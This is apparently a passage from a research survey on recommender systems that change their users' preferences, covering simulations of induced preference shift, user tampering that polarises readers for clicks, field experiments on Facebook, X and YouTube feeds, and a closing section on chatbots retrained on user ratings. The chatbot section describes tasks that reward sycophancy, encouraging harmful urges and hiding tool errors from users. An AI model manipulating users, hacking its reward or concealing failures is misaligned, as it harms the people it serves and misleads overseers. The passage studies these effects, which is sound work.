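Suppose a reader type has an interest of 0.6 in politics, 0.8 in sport and none in anything else, and the site shows it politics. Its interest in politics rises to about 0.602 and its interest in sport falls to about 0.799. Its loyalty rises by 0.018, which raises its odds of supplying the next visitor by about 1.8%. After politics had been shown 100 times in this way, those odds would be at least six times as high. The simulation includes both preference shift and user-base shift. It leaves out the exposure effect, because readers click according to their interests regardless of what is at the top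 of the page.

The recommender is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It trains to predict each reader's click and fills the top spot by sampling from its predictions. Its training doesn't reward it for later effects, but the readers change anyway because the simulation is programmed to change them. Typically, one type of reader came to dominate the site within a few hundred steps.

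### Keeping the most accurate learners

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, running 20 learners side by side, each with its own copy of the audience. Every ten steps, they replaced the four least accurate learners with copies of the four most accurate. Each learner still trained only on the current click, but the selection step compared learners on audiences they had already had time to change. The researchers ran 20 trials with selection and 20 without, starting from the same random seeds.

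With selection, the learners became accurate sooner. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they started.

Some of this could be a by-product of better predictions. An accurate recommender shows readers their favourite topics more often, which makes them more loyal in this simulation, so Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same accuracy. The learners under selection caused less shift than the others at low accuracy, and more only when accuracy was above 60%. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive that selection reveals.

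The 60% figure appears inconsistent with the paper's equations. With ten topics and interests scaled in this way, even a reader with the strongest possible preference for one topic would click on it at most about 24% of the time, so no recommender could predict 60% of clicks. The program may have made readers' choices less random than the equations imply, or measured accuracy in another way. The exact threshold is therefore less reliable than the overall pattern that selection added to the shift only among the better predictors.

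The readers would have shifted under any recommender, so the relevant result is the difference selection made. Selecting for accuracy alone can favour learners that make their audience easier to predict, as with the twenty versions of the sports model earlier. The pattern held as long as the reader types started out roughly equal in number and the rate for loyalty was set higher than the rate for interests.

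In simpler experiments, Krueger and colleagues found that selection was more likely to exploit such effects when the population was large and the intervals were short.

### Moving learners between audiences

Those simpler experiments also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner accepts worse results now to make its audience more predictable, another learner will get the benefit, because the first will have moved on. The selection step is then less likely to favour learners that do this.

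In one experiment, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. In another, the learner repeatedly picks one of two actions. The selfish action earns half a point more than the cooperative one now but reduces the next turn's reward by a full point. A myopic learner should always choose the selfish action because it considers only the immediate reward. Ordinary myopic learners almost always behaved as intended in both experiments. Selection among large populations often produced learners that gave up immediate performance for a later gain, and context swapping made this behaviour nearly as rare as it was without selection.

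Context swapping failed on the news site. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readers shifted when combined with selection, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the audiences become more different from each other over time. A learner that has adapted to a site full of sports fans may be moved to a site full of politics readers, where the best recommendations are different.

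They also found that a myopic objective doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. They gave the problem with two actions to Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore all future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs it still mostly cooperated. If an agent usually repeats its last action, then when it cooperates, it has usually cooperated on the previous turn too. The reward for the earlier cooperation therefore arrives as the agent cooperates again, and the algorithm credits the current action instead of the earlier one. This happened only when they gave the agent a particular starting state and an artificial first memory, so the failure is possible but not common.

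### Learning from a log how preferences change

Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules of preference change by hand. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning them from logged data, so that a company can forecast how a new policy would change its users' preferences before deploying it. Carroll and colleagues needed to know users' true preferences to check the forecasts, so they also used simulated users.

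In the simulation, each preference and each item is a direction on a circle. Engagement is highest when the two directions match and falls as the angle between them grows. Users choose partly at random, favouring items that suit them and items that fill more of the feed.

The users' preferences also shift towards what they expect to see. Carroll and colleagues took this idea from an economic theory of chosen preferences. A user who expects a feed full of cookery will enjoy it more if she comes to like cookery, so her preference drifts that way, although her existing tastes limit the drift. Users overestimate how much the most common items will dominate later feeds. If today's feed is 60% cookery and 40% travel, a user expects about 77% cookery in future. Users in some parts of the circle choose less randomly and are therefore easier to satisfy, so a policy can raise engagement by moving users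 to those parts.

The forecasting model learns only from the feeds users were shown and the choices they made, data a real company would have. For each user, a neural network turns this history into a probability distribution over current preferences. A formula called the choice model converts a preference into the chance of picking each item from the next feed. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices match the recorded ones. Carroll and colleagues trained it on 7,500 histories of ten steps each and held back another 2,500 for testing.

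To forecast the effect of a new policy, the program draws a feed from that policy, draws a choice from the model's predictions, adds both to the history and repeats. The average over many runs estimates what people's preferences would become under the policy. This estimate is more likely to be right if the original log came from many different policies, because otherwise a new policy can produce histories unlike anything in the training data.

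The engineers have to supply the choice model because a log alone isn't enough to separate what people want from how consistently they choose it. Someone who picks cookery over travel 60% of the time may like it slightly more and choose carefully, or like it much more and choose carelessly. In the simulation, a somewhat inaccurate choice model did little harm to the estimated preferences. The errors also made predictions of recorded choices worse, which real engineers could observe.

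### Natural shifts and the distance from them

A company that can forecast how preferences will change still has to decide whether to prevent the change. Carroll and colleagues name some shifts they consider reasonably safe and measure how far a policy departs from them, which avoids having to define a bad shift. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the "natural preference shift", the way a person's preferences would develop with a recommender that chose at random. They would prefer to know how preferences would develop if people could see and consider everything on offer, but nobody can collect that data.

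The distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chose at step t under the policy, uₜ is the user's preference at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preference the same user would have had under the safe shift. Each product is the item's value according to the preference in that product, E is the expected value, and the sum is over all steps.

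Suppose a viewer has come to love celebrity gossip and values a gossip clip at 0.9. If she would have valued it at 0.3 after the same period with a random feed, choosing the clip adds 0.6 to the distance. If she would have developed nearly the same taste anyway and valued it at 0.85, choosing it adds only 0.05.

A random feed is not a neutral baseline, though. If 70% of a site's content is gossip, about 70% of a random feed will be too, and the "natural" shift will reflect whatever suppliers chose to produce. In the simulation, people with the random recommender also drifted, but in the opposite direction to where the trained policies pushed them.

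### What the longer horizon changed

Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic policy with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. They also trained versions of each that were rewarded for keeping users close to the safe shifts. The table gives the value of the items people chose, judged by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences and their natural preferences. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

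| Policy | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy moved users into one small region of the circle, far from where they had started. It earned 31% more engagement than the myopic policy, but the items users ended up choosing had negative value when judged by their initial or natural preferences. The myopic policy moved users in the same direction, but less strongly. Its objective didn't reward changing users for later gain, but they still adapted to the feeds it gave them, much as plain retraining raised sports viewing in the earlier example.

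Carroll and colleagues report that the long-horizon policy scores 35% worse than the myopic one, which scores 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon policy. These percentages compare totals that include engagement, so they don't measure how much further one policy moved people than another. The ranking also depends on the score used, since by engagement alone the long-horizon policy comes first and its penalized version last. The penalized policies were trained on the same three equally weighted quantities that make up the total, so it isn't surprising that they did well on it.

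The penalty also reduced the long-horizon policy's engagement by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalized policy got only about 8% less engagement than the myopic policy, which may be the more realistic alternative for many companies.

A real company would have to calculate these scores with the learned model instead of the true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues did so, the penalized policy still ranked above the unpenalized one, but the model overestimated the unpenalized long-horizon policy, which most needed checking. It put that policy's total at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33, and the value of people's choices by their natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. Ranking policies by these estimates would have led a company to the right choice here, but approving any policy above a fixed score could have let the unpenalized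 one through.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a sharper example of a policy that changes people for later gain. It defines user tampering as a recommender changing people's opinions to increase engagement. In the paper's terms, tampering is learnable if the system can influence opinions and would increase its expected reward by doing so. A policy exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

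This definition can separate influence that training rewarded from incidental influence, but applying it requires retraining the same system on people whom recommendations can't affect. Researchers can do that in a simulation by deleting one rule, but a company can't with its customers.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 political articles in sequence, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user's chance of clicking on each source is fixed, except that articles from the opposing side gradually raise the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75%. This effect is a simplified version of a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and co-authors that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

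The recommender used Q-learning, this time with credit for future clicks. It could observe only how many articles from each source it had recommended and how many of those the user had clicked, not anyone's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it on five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and ran 10,000 test sessions with each.

With left-wing users, the policy recommended centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The centrist user got articles that suited him, because the policy had no way to polarize him in this simulation. The same three phases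 appeared with users who had not been part of the training.

Simple arithmetic shows why a recommender can get more clicks by first showing articles the user is less likely to click. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing article she sees raises her click rate on left-wing articles by 3 percentage points. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 9 clicks on average. Ten right-wing articles followed by twenty left-wing ones would bring 1 click and then 12, for a total of 13. Showing the first right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.2 of a click on average but adds 0.03 of a click to every later left-wing article, so seven of those make up the loss. A myopic policy would show her only left-wing articles, because they are always more likely to get the next click.

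In the actual simulation, however, the gain from tampering seems to have been small. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude policy that recommends sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever has had the most success. It performed about as well, possibly helped by a few polarizing articles it showed by chance. They find this troubling, because training produced a policy that tampered every time they repeated it, even though a less manipulative policy was nearly as good. The result is also hopeful, because it suggests that a platform could rule out tampering with little loss in performance, at least for users like these.

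A platform could also deliberately change people's opinions. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. He writes that his thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening or that current systems could do it.

### Changes that users welcome

Suppose the viewer in the earlier example had come to love opera instead of gossip. If an opera clip is now worth 0.9 to her and would have been worth 0.3 after a random feed, the distance is again 0.6. She might be glad to have come to love opera and regret coming to love gossip, but the formula penalizes both changes equally.

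*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) raises this objection against Carroll and colleagues by name. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them, as one of the paper's two authors does. People also care about how their preferences change, and may welcome a change that comes from study but resent the same change if someone else engineered it. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis can establish that a recommender changed someone, but not whether the change was welcome.

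Carroll and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that a large distance should prompt further investigation. This is a reasonable defence of using the distance as an alarm, since a person can look into the opera and the gossip and treat them differently. The defence is weaker when the distance is used as a penalty in training, because the policy will then avoid both.

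Kasirzadeh and Evans see a similar problem with rewarding a recommender according to a model of what the user originally wanted. Such a reward would remove the gain from tampering. But if someone became interested in politics through friends, the system would keep withholding political articles because its model of her was out of date.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell people how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. It could also show people what it thinks they like and ask whether they agree. Someone who has watched several 1970s musicals could then say it was a passing mood. But asking for consent requires predicting how each recommendation will affect the person, which is the same difficult estimate that Carroll and colleagues need. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a system might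 change people's meta-preferences first and then get their approval honestly. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

Another approach is to limit the amount of influence without judging its direction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in a single step and another on the total shift over a period. The opera lover's tastes would then change slowly rather than not at all. But the limits need a baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of development. A teenager's tastes, for example, may change a great deal in a year without a recommender's influence.

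It can also be unclear whether a preference has changed or the person has only discovered it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents an economic model in which consumers learn what they like from what they have consumed, and a provider can arrange their experiences to help them learn or to keep them mistaken. They learn most when they try goods one at a time. For example, a viewer who has only seen a presenter on cookery programmes can't tell whether she likes the presenter or the cookery. If a feed keeps pairing the two, her clicks may rest on a false belief about her own tastes, even though her underlying preferences haven't changed.

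### From simulated users to real ones

Each of these simulations is designed so that users can change in a way that benefits the recommender. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that the shift in their news site occurs by construction. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentives, and that real settings may differ. The results therefore show that if changing people benefits the recommender, ordinary selection or long-horizon training can find a policy that does so without anyone intending it. They don't show whether real people respond to recommendations in that way.

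The incentive to polarize users also depends on how strongly they respond. In the arithmetic above, each right-wing article raised the chance of later clicks by 3 percentage points. If it raised the chance by only half a point, it would take 40 later left-wing articles to make up for the clicks lost by showing it, but the session has only 30 articles. Users would still become slightly more polarized whenever they saw the other side, but a policy trained on sessions of that length would have no incentive to polarize them. A longer horizon could restore the incentive, but the system would then have to detect a very small effect in noisy data, and the user might stop visiting before later clicks made up for the loss.

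Evidence from real users in *Stay or Stray* (2026) supports the assumption that a recommender affects who remains in its audience. The paper reports that the rate at which users left a commercial music recommender was highly correlated with how well the service matched their preferences. That resembles the loyalty rule on the simulated news site, though a correlation doesn't establish that poor matches drove people away. The model built on this finding keeps each person's preferences fixed, so it covers only user-base shift.

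Evidence from TikTok fits the simulations less well. According to *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), people spend much of each day's viewing on a small number of topics, but those topics change often and never settle. Recommendations also became more individual over time instead of converging on trending videos. On the simulated news site, by contrast, interest in a topic rises every time the site shows it, and Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon policy left everyone with nearly the same interests. People who tire of a topic would be harder to steer towards a lasting preference. But TikTok's recommender chose the videos throughout, so its choices may partly explain the changes in topic.

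*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their existing preferences. Simulations in which every recommendation influences its recipient may therefore overstate how much a policy can gain by changing its users, though this model is also theoretical.

If such a model left out the recommender's own learning, a company fitting it to logs could easily mistake the effects of that learning for a change in what users want. In a randomized field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial content, and users' engagement remained changed after the campaign ended. The paper attributes the lasting change largely to the recommender, which had trained on responses to the campaign and reallocated people's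 feeds among categories. On this account, the campaign revealed tastes that people already had, and the system then served those tastes better.

Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate another difficulty with two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their logs are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics. A model of how reading about politics changes people would also have to treat them differently.

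A company could test a fitted model without observing preferences directly. It could train the model on logs from several past policies, use it to predict how a new policy would change people's choices over six months, and deploy that policy to a randomly chosen group. Randomly filled slots would show whether people's responses had changed as predicted. Carroll and colleagues suggest that predicting behaviour successfully would justify some confidence in a model's estimates of preferences. The prediction would need to hold for a policy unlike those in the logs, because a long-horizon policy that has found a new way to change people will produce histories unlike any the model has seen.

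## Field experiments on what feeds do to users' attitudes

Researchers can study how feeds affect real people, without first modelling how preferences change, by randomly assigning users to different feeds and surveying them afterwards. The largest experiments of this kind concern politics, where there are established survey measures of what people think. One is affective polarization, or hostility towards the opposing party, which surveys measure with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Political opinions differ from tastes in videos, but a change in someone's opinions is a change in the person, while their clicks may change for other reasons.

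The experiments measure what people consume, the opinions they report, the accounts they follow and what they say they want to see. A feed can change any one of these without changing the others.

### What people consume

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election, with more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked one. They spent much less time on the platforms than users who kept the ranked feed. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook, according to a summary by IDDP, an institute at George Washington University (*How do social media feed algorithms affect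 attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

The ranked feed also kept people more active on X, formerly Twitter. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 82.1% of those moved to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 11% of ranked posts and 27% of chronological posts, while political activists supplied 27% of ranked posts and 22% of chronological posts.

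Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the common worry that YouTube's recommendations trap people in one-sided viewing. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they built a site that resembled YouTube. Participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each further video from four recommendations. Two of the four took the same side as the video just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often in the slanted version than in the balanced one, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often.

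Exposure alone could produce a difference this large. Someone who picks at random from balanced lists chooses the first video's side half the time. With slanted lists, the chance is 75% for the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53% for the next three, because picking a video from the other side tilts the next list toward that side. The average is about 62%, 12 points higher than with balanced lists. People did favour their own side by 4 to 5 points more than random choice would predict, but they did so with both kinds of list.

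Outside researchers can't randomize YouTube's recommendations, so *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts. Four bots watched the same 60 videos that a real person had watched. One then continued through that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed the recommendations, for example by always playing the video listed as "up next". The experiment used 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched far-right content.

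On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people had, especially when the person watched a lot of far-right content. The estimated gap was 0.029 points for the "up next" bot and 0.047 for the bot that picked at random from the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. Recommendations didn't become more extreme as the bots watched more of them. When bots switched from far-right videos to moderate ones, far-right videos mostly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few stayed on the homepage.

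Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch on YouTube. Their results are good evidence that the recommender was not pushing typical viewers to extremes in early 2023, when the bots ran. But the comparison treats a person's existing taste as given, even if years of earlier recommendations helped to form it, and the bots have no opinions that a video could change. The researchers add that their findings apply only to the years after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender, and that their study was not a true field experiment.

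### What opinions people report

The chronological feed changed what people saw, but Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. According to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, other experiments in the same collaboration that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources didn't change attitudes either.

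The Facebook result was later disputed. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and co-authors pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, while the experiment was running, to reduce misinformation. The control group's feed therefore probably contained less misinformation than usual. This mainly affects the finding that chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content, because part of that gap may have come from the temporary measures. The null result on attitudes is also less general, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used during an unusual few months. Facebook's ordinary ranking might have had a different effect.

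Liu and colleagues also found little change in attitudes. They measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their three experiments with slanted recommendations could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Slanted recommendations had a significant effect in only two comparisons, both in the third experiment, where they made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

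The first video had a larger effect. Among moderates, being assigned a conservative first video instead of a liberal one shifted opinions by up to two or three times the smallest detectable amount. Videos could therefore persuade people, but the slanted lists barely changed which ones they watched, since a difference of 12 percentage points over four choices is only about half a video.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how often X users saw hostile or antidemocratic political posts. During the 2024 US election campaign, participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as animosity towards the other party or support for political violence,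 and flagged any post with at least four. In one experiment, after three days with normal feeds, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for a week, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

| Experiment | Participants | Length of treatment | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
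| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 per platform | 3 months | Ranked to chronological | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | About 7,500 in three experiments | About 23 minutes | Balanced to slanted | Mostly none, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, reduced exposure | 727 | 7 days | Fewer hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, increased exposure | 529 | 7 days | More hostile posts | 2.48 degrees colder |
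| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Chronological to ranked | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Ranked to chronological | None detected |

Piccardi and colleagues' estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees for the cooling. Northeastern Global News, the news site of one author's university, also reports shifts of about two points for the version of the study that *Science* published in 2025.

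The preprint equates these shifts with at least three years of change in Americans' average hostility towards the other party. This comparison helps convey their size, but doesn't show that they would last. Participants took the final survey the day after the experiment ended, and by then the effects on the anger and sadness they had reported while scrolling were no longer significant. Experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also warn against generalizing from the most heated part of a campaign and from people whose feeds were already full of politics.

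A platform wouldn't necessarily gain from making its users more hostile. In the preprint, neither treatment significantly changed how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reshared posts. The experiment is therefore evidence that a feed can change users, but not that training on engagement rewards the change. It also couldn't show whether people who become more hostile engage more months later, a delayed gain that a long-horizon policy could learn to pursue.

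Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's ranked feed moved a combined index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of people moved to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization or party loyalty.

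The two results are compatible because X's ranking changed many things about the feed at once, while the browser extension changed only the posts most likely to affect hostility. It is harder to explain why switching the ranked feed on changed people's opinions but switching it off did not change them back.

### Whom people follow

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in which accounts people followed. After seven weeks, 11.7% of people moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' data, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The move didn't make people more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Moving people off the ranked feed had no significant effect on whom they followed.

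A follow outlasts the recommendation that led to it. Someone who follows an activist she found through the ranked feed will still see his posts if she switches to the chronological feed a year later. The ranked feed had this lasting effect in the fairly small group whose feeds the researchers recorded. People who had been moved to it would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their *chronological* feeds than people who had never left the chronological setting.

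This could also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no effect on attitudes. Participants had used ranked feeds before it began, and their chronological feeds still showed posts from friends and pages they had chosen during that time. The experiment therefore measured the effect of removing the ranking after it had influenced those choices.

The explanation depends on comparing different people, however, because Gauthier and colleagues didn't switch the ranked feed on and then off for the same participants. The 24% of participants who began on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and were on average older and more educated than the rest. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they want to control what they see.

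Follows that persist after a feed's model changes are also a kind of memory that the basic theory of performative prediction leaves out. The accounts a person followed because of an old model still affect the data for a new one, even if the person's opinions never changed.

### What people say they want

A feed can serve people badly without changing them if engagement is a poor guide to what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with users' stated preferences. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets, usually mixed together in random order, and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether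 they wanted to see more like it.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets each user rated highest. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's views. Nobody used this timeline as a feed, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to it over time.

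Users' engagement can differ from their stated preferences without those preferences having changed. For years, someone may have replied angrily to a certain kind of tweet while sincerely saying she doesn't want more like it. But Twitter's model was trained on replies, not survey answers, so it would keep showing her such tweets.

This seems to conflict with Piccardi and colleagues' finding that hostile posts in their participants' feeds got no more engagement than moderate political ones. That finding makes it unclear why ranking by engagement would favour hostility. Part of the explanation may be that X had already selected the posts in those feeds. If its ranking had left out moderate posts that few people would engage with, the remaining moderate posts would be unusually engaging. The feeds could then show no difference even if hostile posts get more engagement in general. Piccardi and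 colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, and they suggest that ranking by engagement probably amplifies hostile content for this reason.

### Changing one feed while the system stays the same

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed the feeds of thousands of people, while the platforms' models continued to train on many millions of other users. The experiments were too small to give publishers and politicians a reason to write differently. Part of the feedback loop did operate, since someone moved to X's ranked feed could get recommendations that responded to their own clicks for seven weeks. But the participants' clicks would hardly affect a model trained on all of a platform's users.

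These experiments therefore estimate how people respond to a different feed, given today's model and today's population, but not how much the model and the population have changed each other over the years. Simple algebra shows how much the two effects can differ.

Let *a* be the number of degrees by which a user's feelings towards the other party cool for each extra hostile post per hundred in the feed. An experiment on individuals can estimate *a*. Let *b* be the number of hostile posts per hundred that retraining adds to the feed when the whole population cools by one degree. An experiment on a few thousand users can't estimate *b*, because they are too few to change the model. Now suppose a platform changes its ranking so that everyone sees 5 more hostile posts per hundred. People cool by 5*a* degrees, and retraining then adds another 5*ab* hostile posts. These cool people further, and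 so on. As long as *ab* lies between −1 and 1, the total is

5a × (1 + ab + (ab)² + …) = 5a / (1 − ab)

| Direct effect (5a) | Posts added by retraining per degree of cooling (b) | Eventual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 4 | 5 degrees |
| 1 degree | 0 | 1 degree |
| 3 degrees | 0 | 3 degrees |
| 3 degrees | −1 | About 1.9 degrees |

The experiments by Piccardi and colleagues had margins of error of about 2 degrees. An experiment with that margin would probably miss the 1-degree direct effect in the first row, even though the loop eventually multiplies it by five. It would probably detect the 3-degree effect in the third row, where there is no loop. Neither a null result nor a positive one can therefore establish whether a loop exists. In the last row, people who have grown colder click on fewer hostile posts, so retraining partly reverses the original change.

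The result on X could also have arisen without a feedback loop. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. If engineers had written a fixed rule favouring conservative activists, the ranked feed could have changed users' opinions in the same way, even if the model had never learned from clicks.

### An experiment that would test the loop

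*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to a test. It describes interactive experiments with hundreds of people whose activity continually updated the rankings, so the rankings and the group could influence each other. The paper concludes that rewarding engagement and personalizing the rankings both amplify extremism and polarization. But a ranking by popularity is much simpler than a platform's trained model, and experiments of this size can't reproduce years of adaptation by users and publishers.

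To test the loop on a real platform, researchers would have to randomize whole communities. Suppose a platform identifies 40 regions or language groups whose members rarely follow accounts in the others, and gives each its own copy of the same ranking model. A shared model would carry effects from one community to another, as in Google's experiments. In 20 communities, each copy retrains on people's responses to its own rankings. In the other 20, each copy retrains just as often and on as much data, but only on responses from a small panel of local users who see posts in random order. The panel data can still reflect the news and changing tastes, but contains much less behaviour caused by the model's own rankings.

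The experiment would need to run for several years so that publishers had time to respond. Each year, researchers would ask people about their opinions and what they want to see, and record whom they follow. They would include people who had left the platform, so that a change in who uses it wouldn't be mistaken for a change in users' opinions. If the loop affects attitudes, the two sets of communities should start out alike and gradually diverge, first in what the feeds show and then in what people think. If the feeds diverge but opinions don't, the loop has changed only what people consume.

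Such an experiment could detect only fairly large effects, however many users took part, because its precision would depend mainly on the number of communities. Suppose that, even without the intervention, the change in average warmth towards the other party would vary across communities with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Comparing 20 communities with 20 others would then give a standard error of about 0.95 degrees, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about 2.7 degrees. It could detect the 4-degree gap between the first two rows of the table, but it would probably not detect a loop that doubled a direct effect from 1 degree to 2.

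## Chatbots trained on users' approval

The field experiments on feeds changed what people saw, but hardly any of people's responses went back into the models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues instead retrained a chatbot repeatedly on ratings from simulated users. Carroll had earlier worked on the simulated recommender that gained engagement by changing its users' preferences.

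Companies have good reason to train chatbots on ratings such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, because users supply them for free and paid annotators are expensive. The risk is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve the measure's purpose.

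### Four simulated tasks

Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which a bad reply might earn a good rating:

- In the therapy task, users describe an urge to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and reward the chatbot for encouraging them.
- In the booking task, the chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users give poor ratings if the chatbot mentions the error.
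- In the advice task, users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. Those who try it have a good experience and may then rate the chatbot's later replies more highly.
- In the political task, users hint at their views and reward agreement.

A language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers label the best-rated sixteenth as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad. They then train the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely without needing two answers to the same question. The new version holds the next round of conversations, so each round of training uses replies from the current version of the chatbot.

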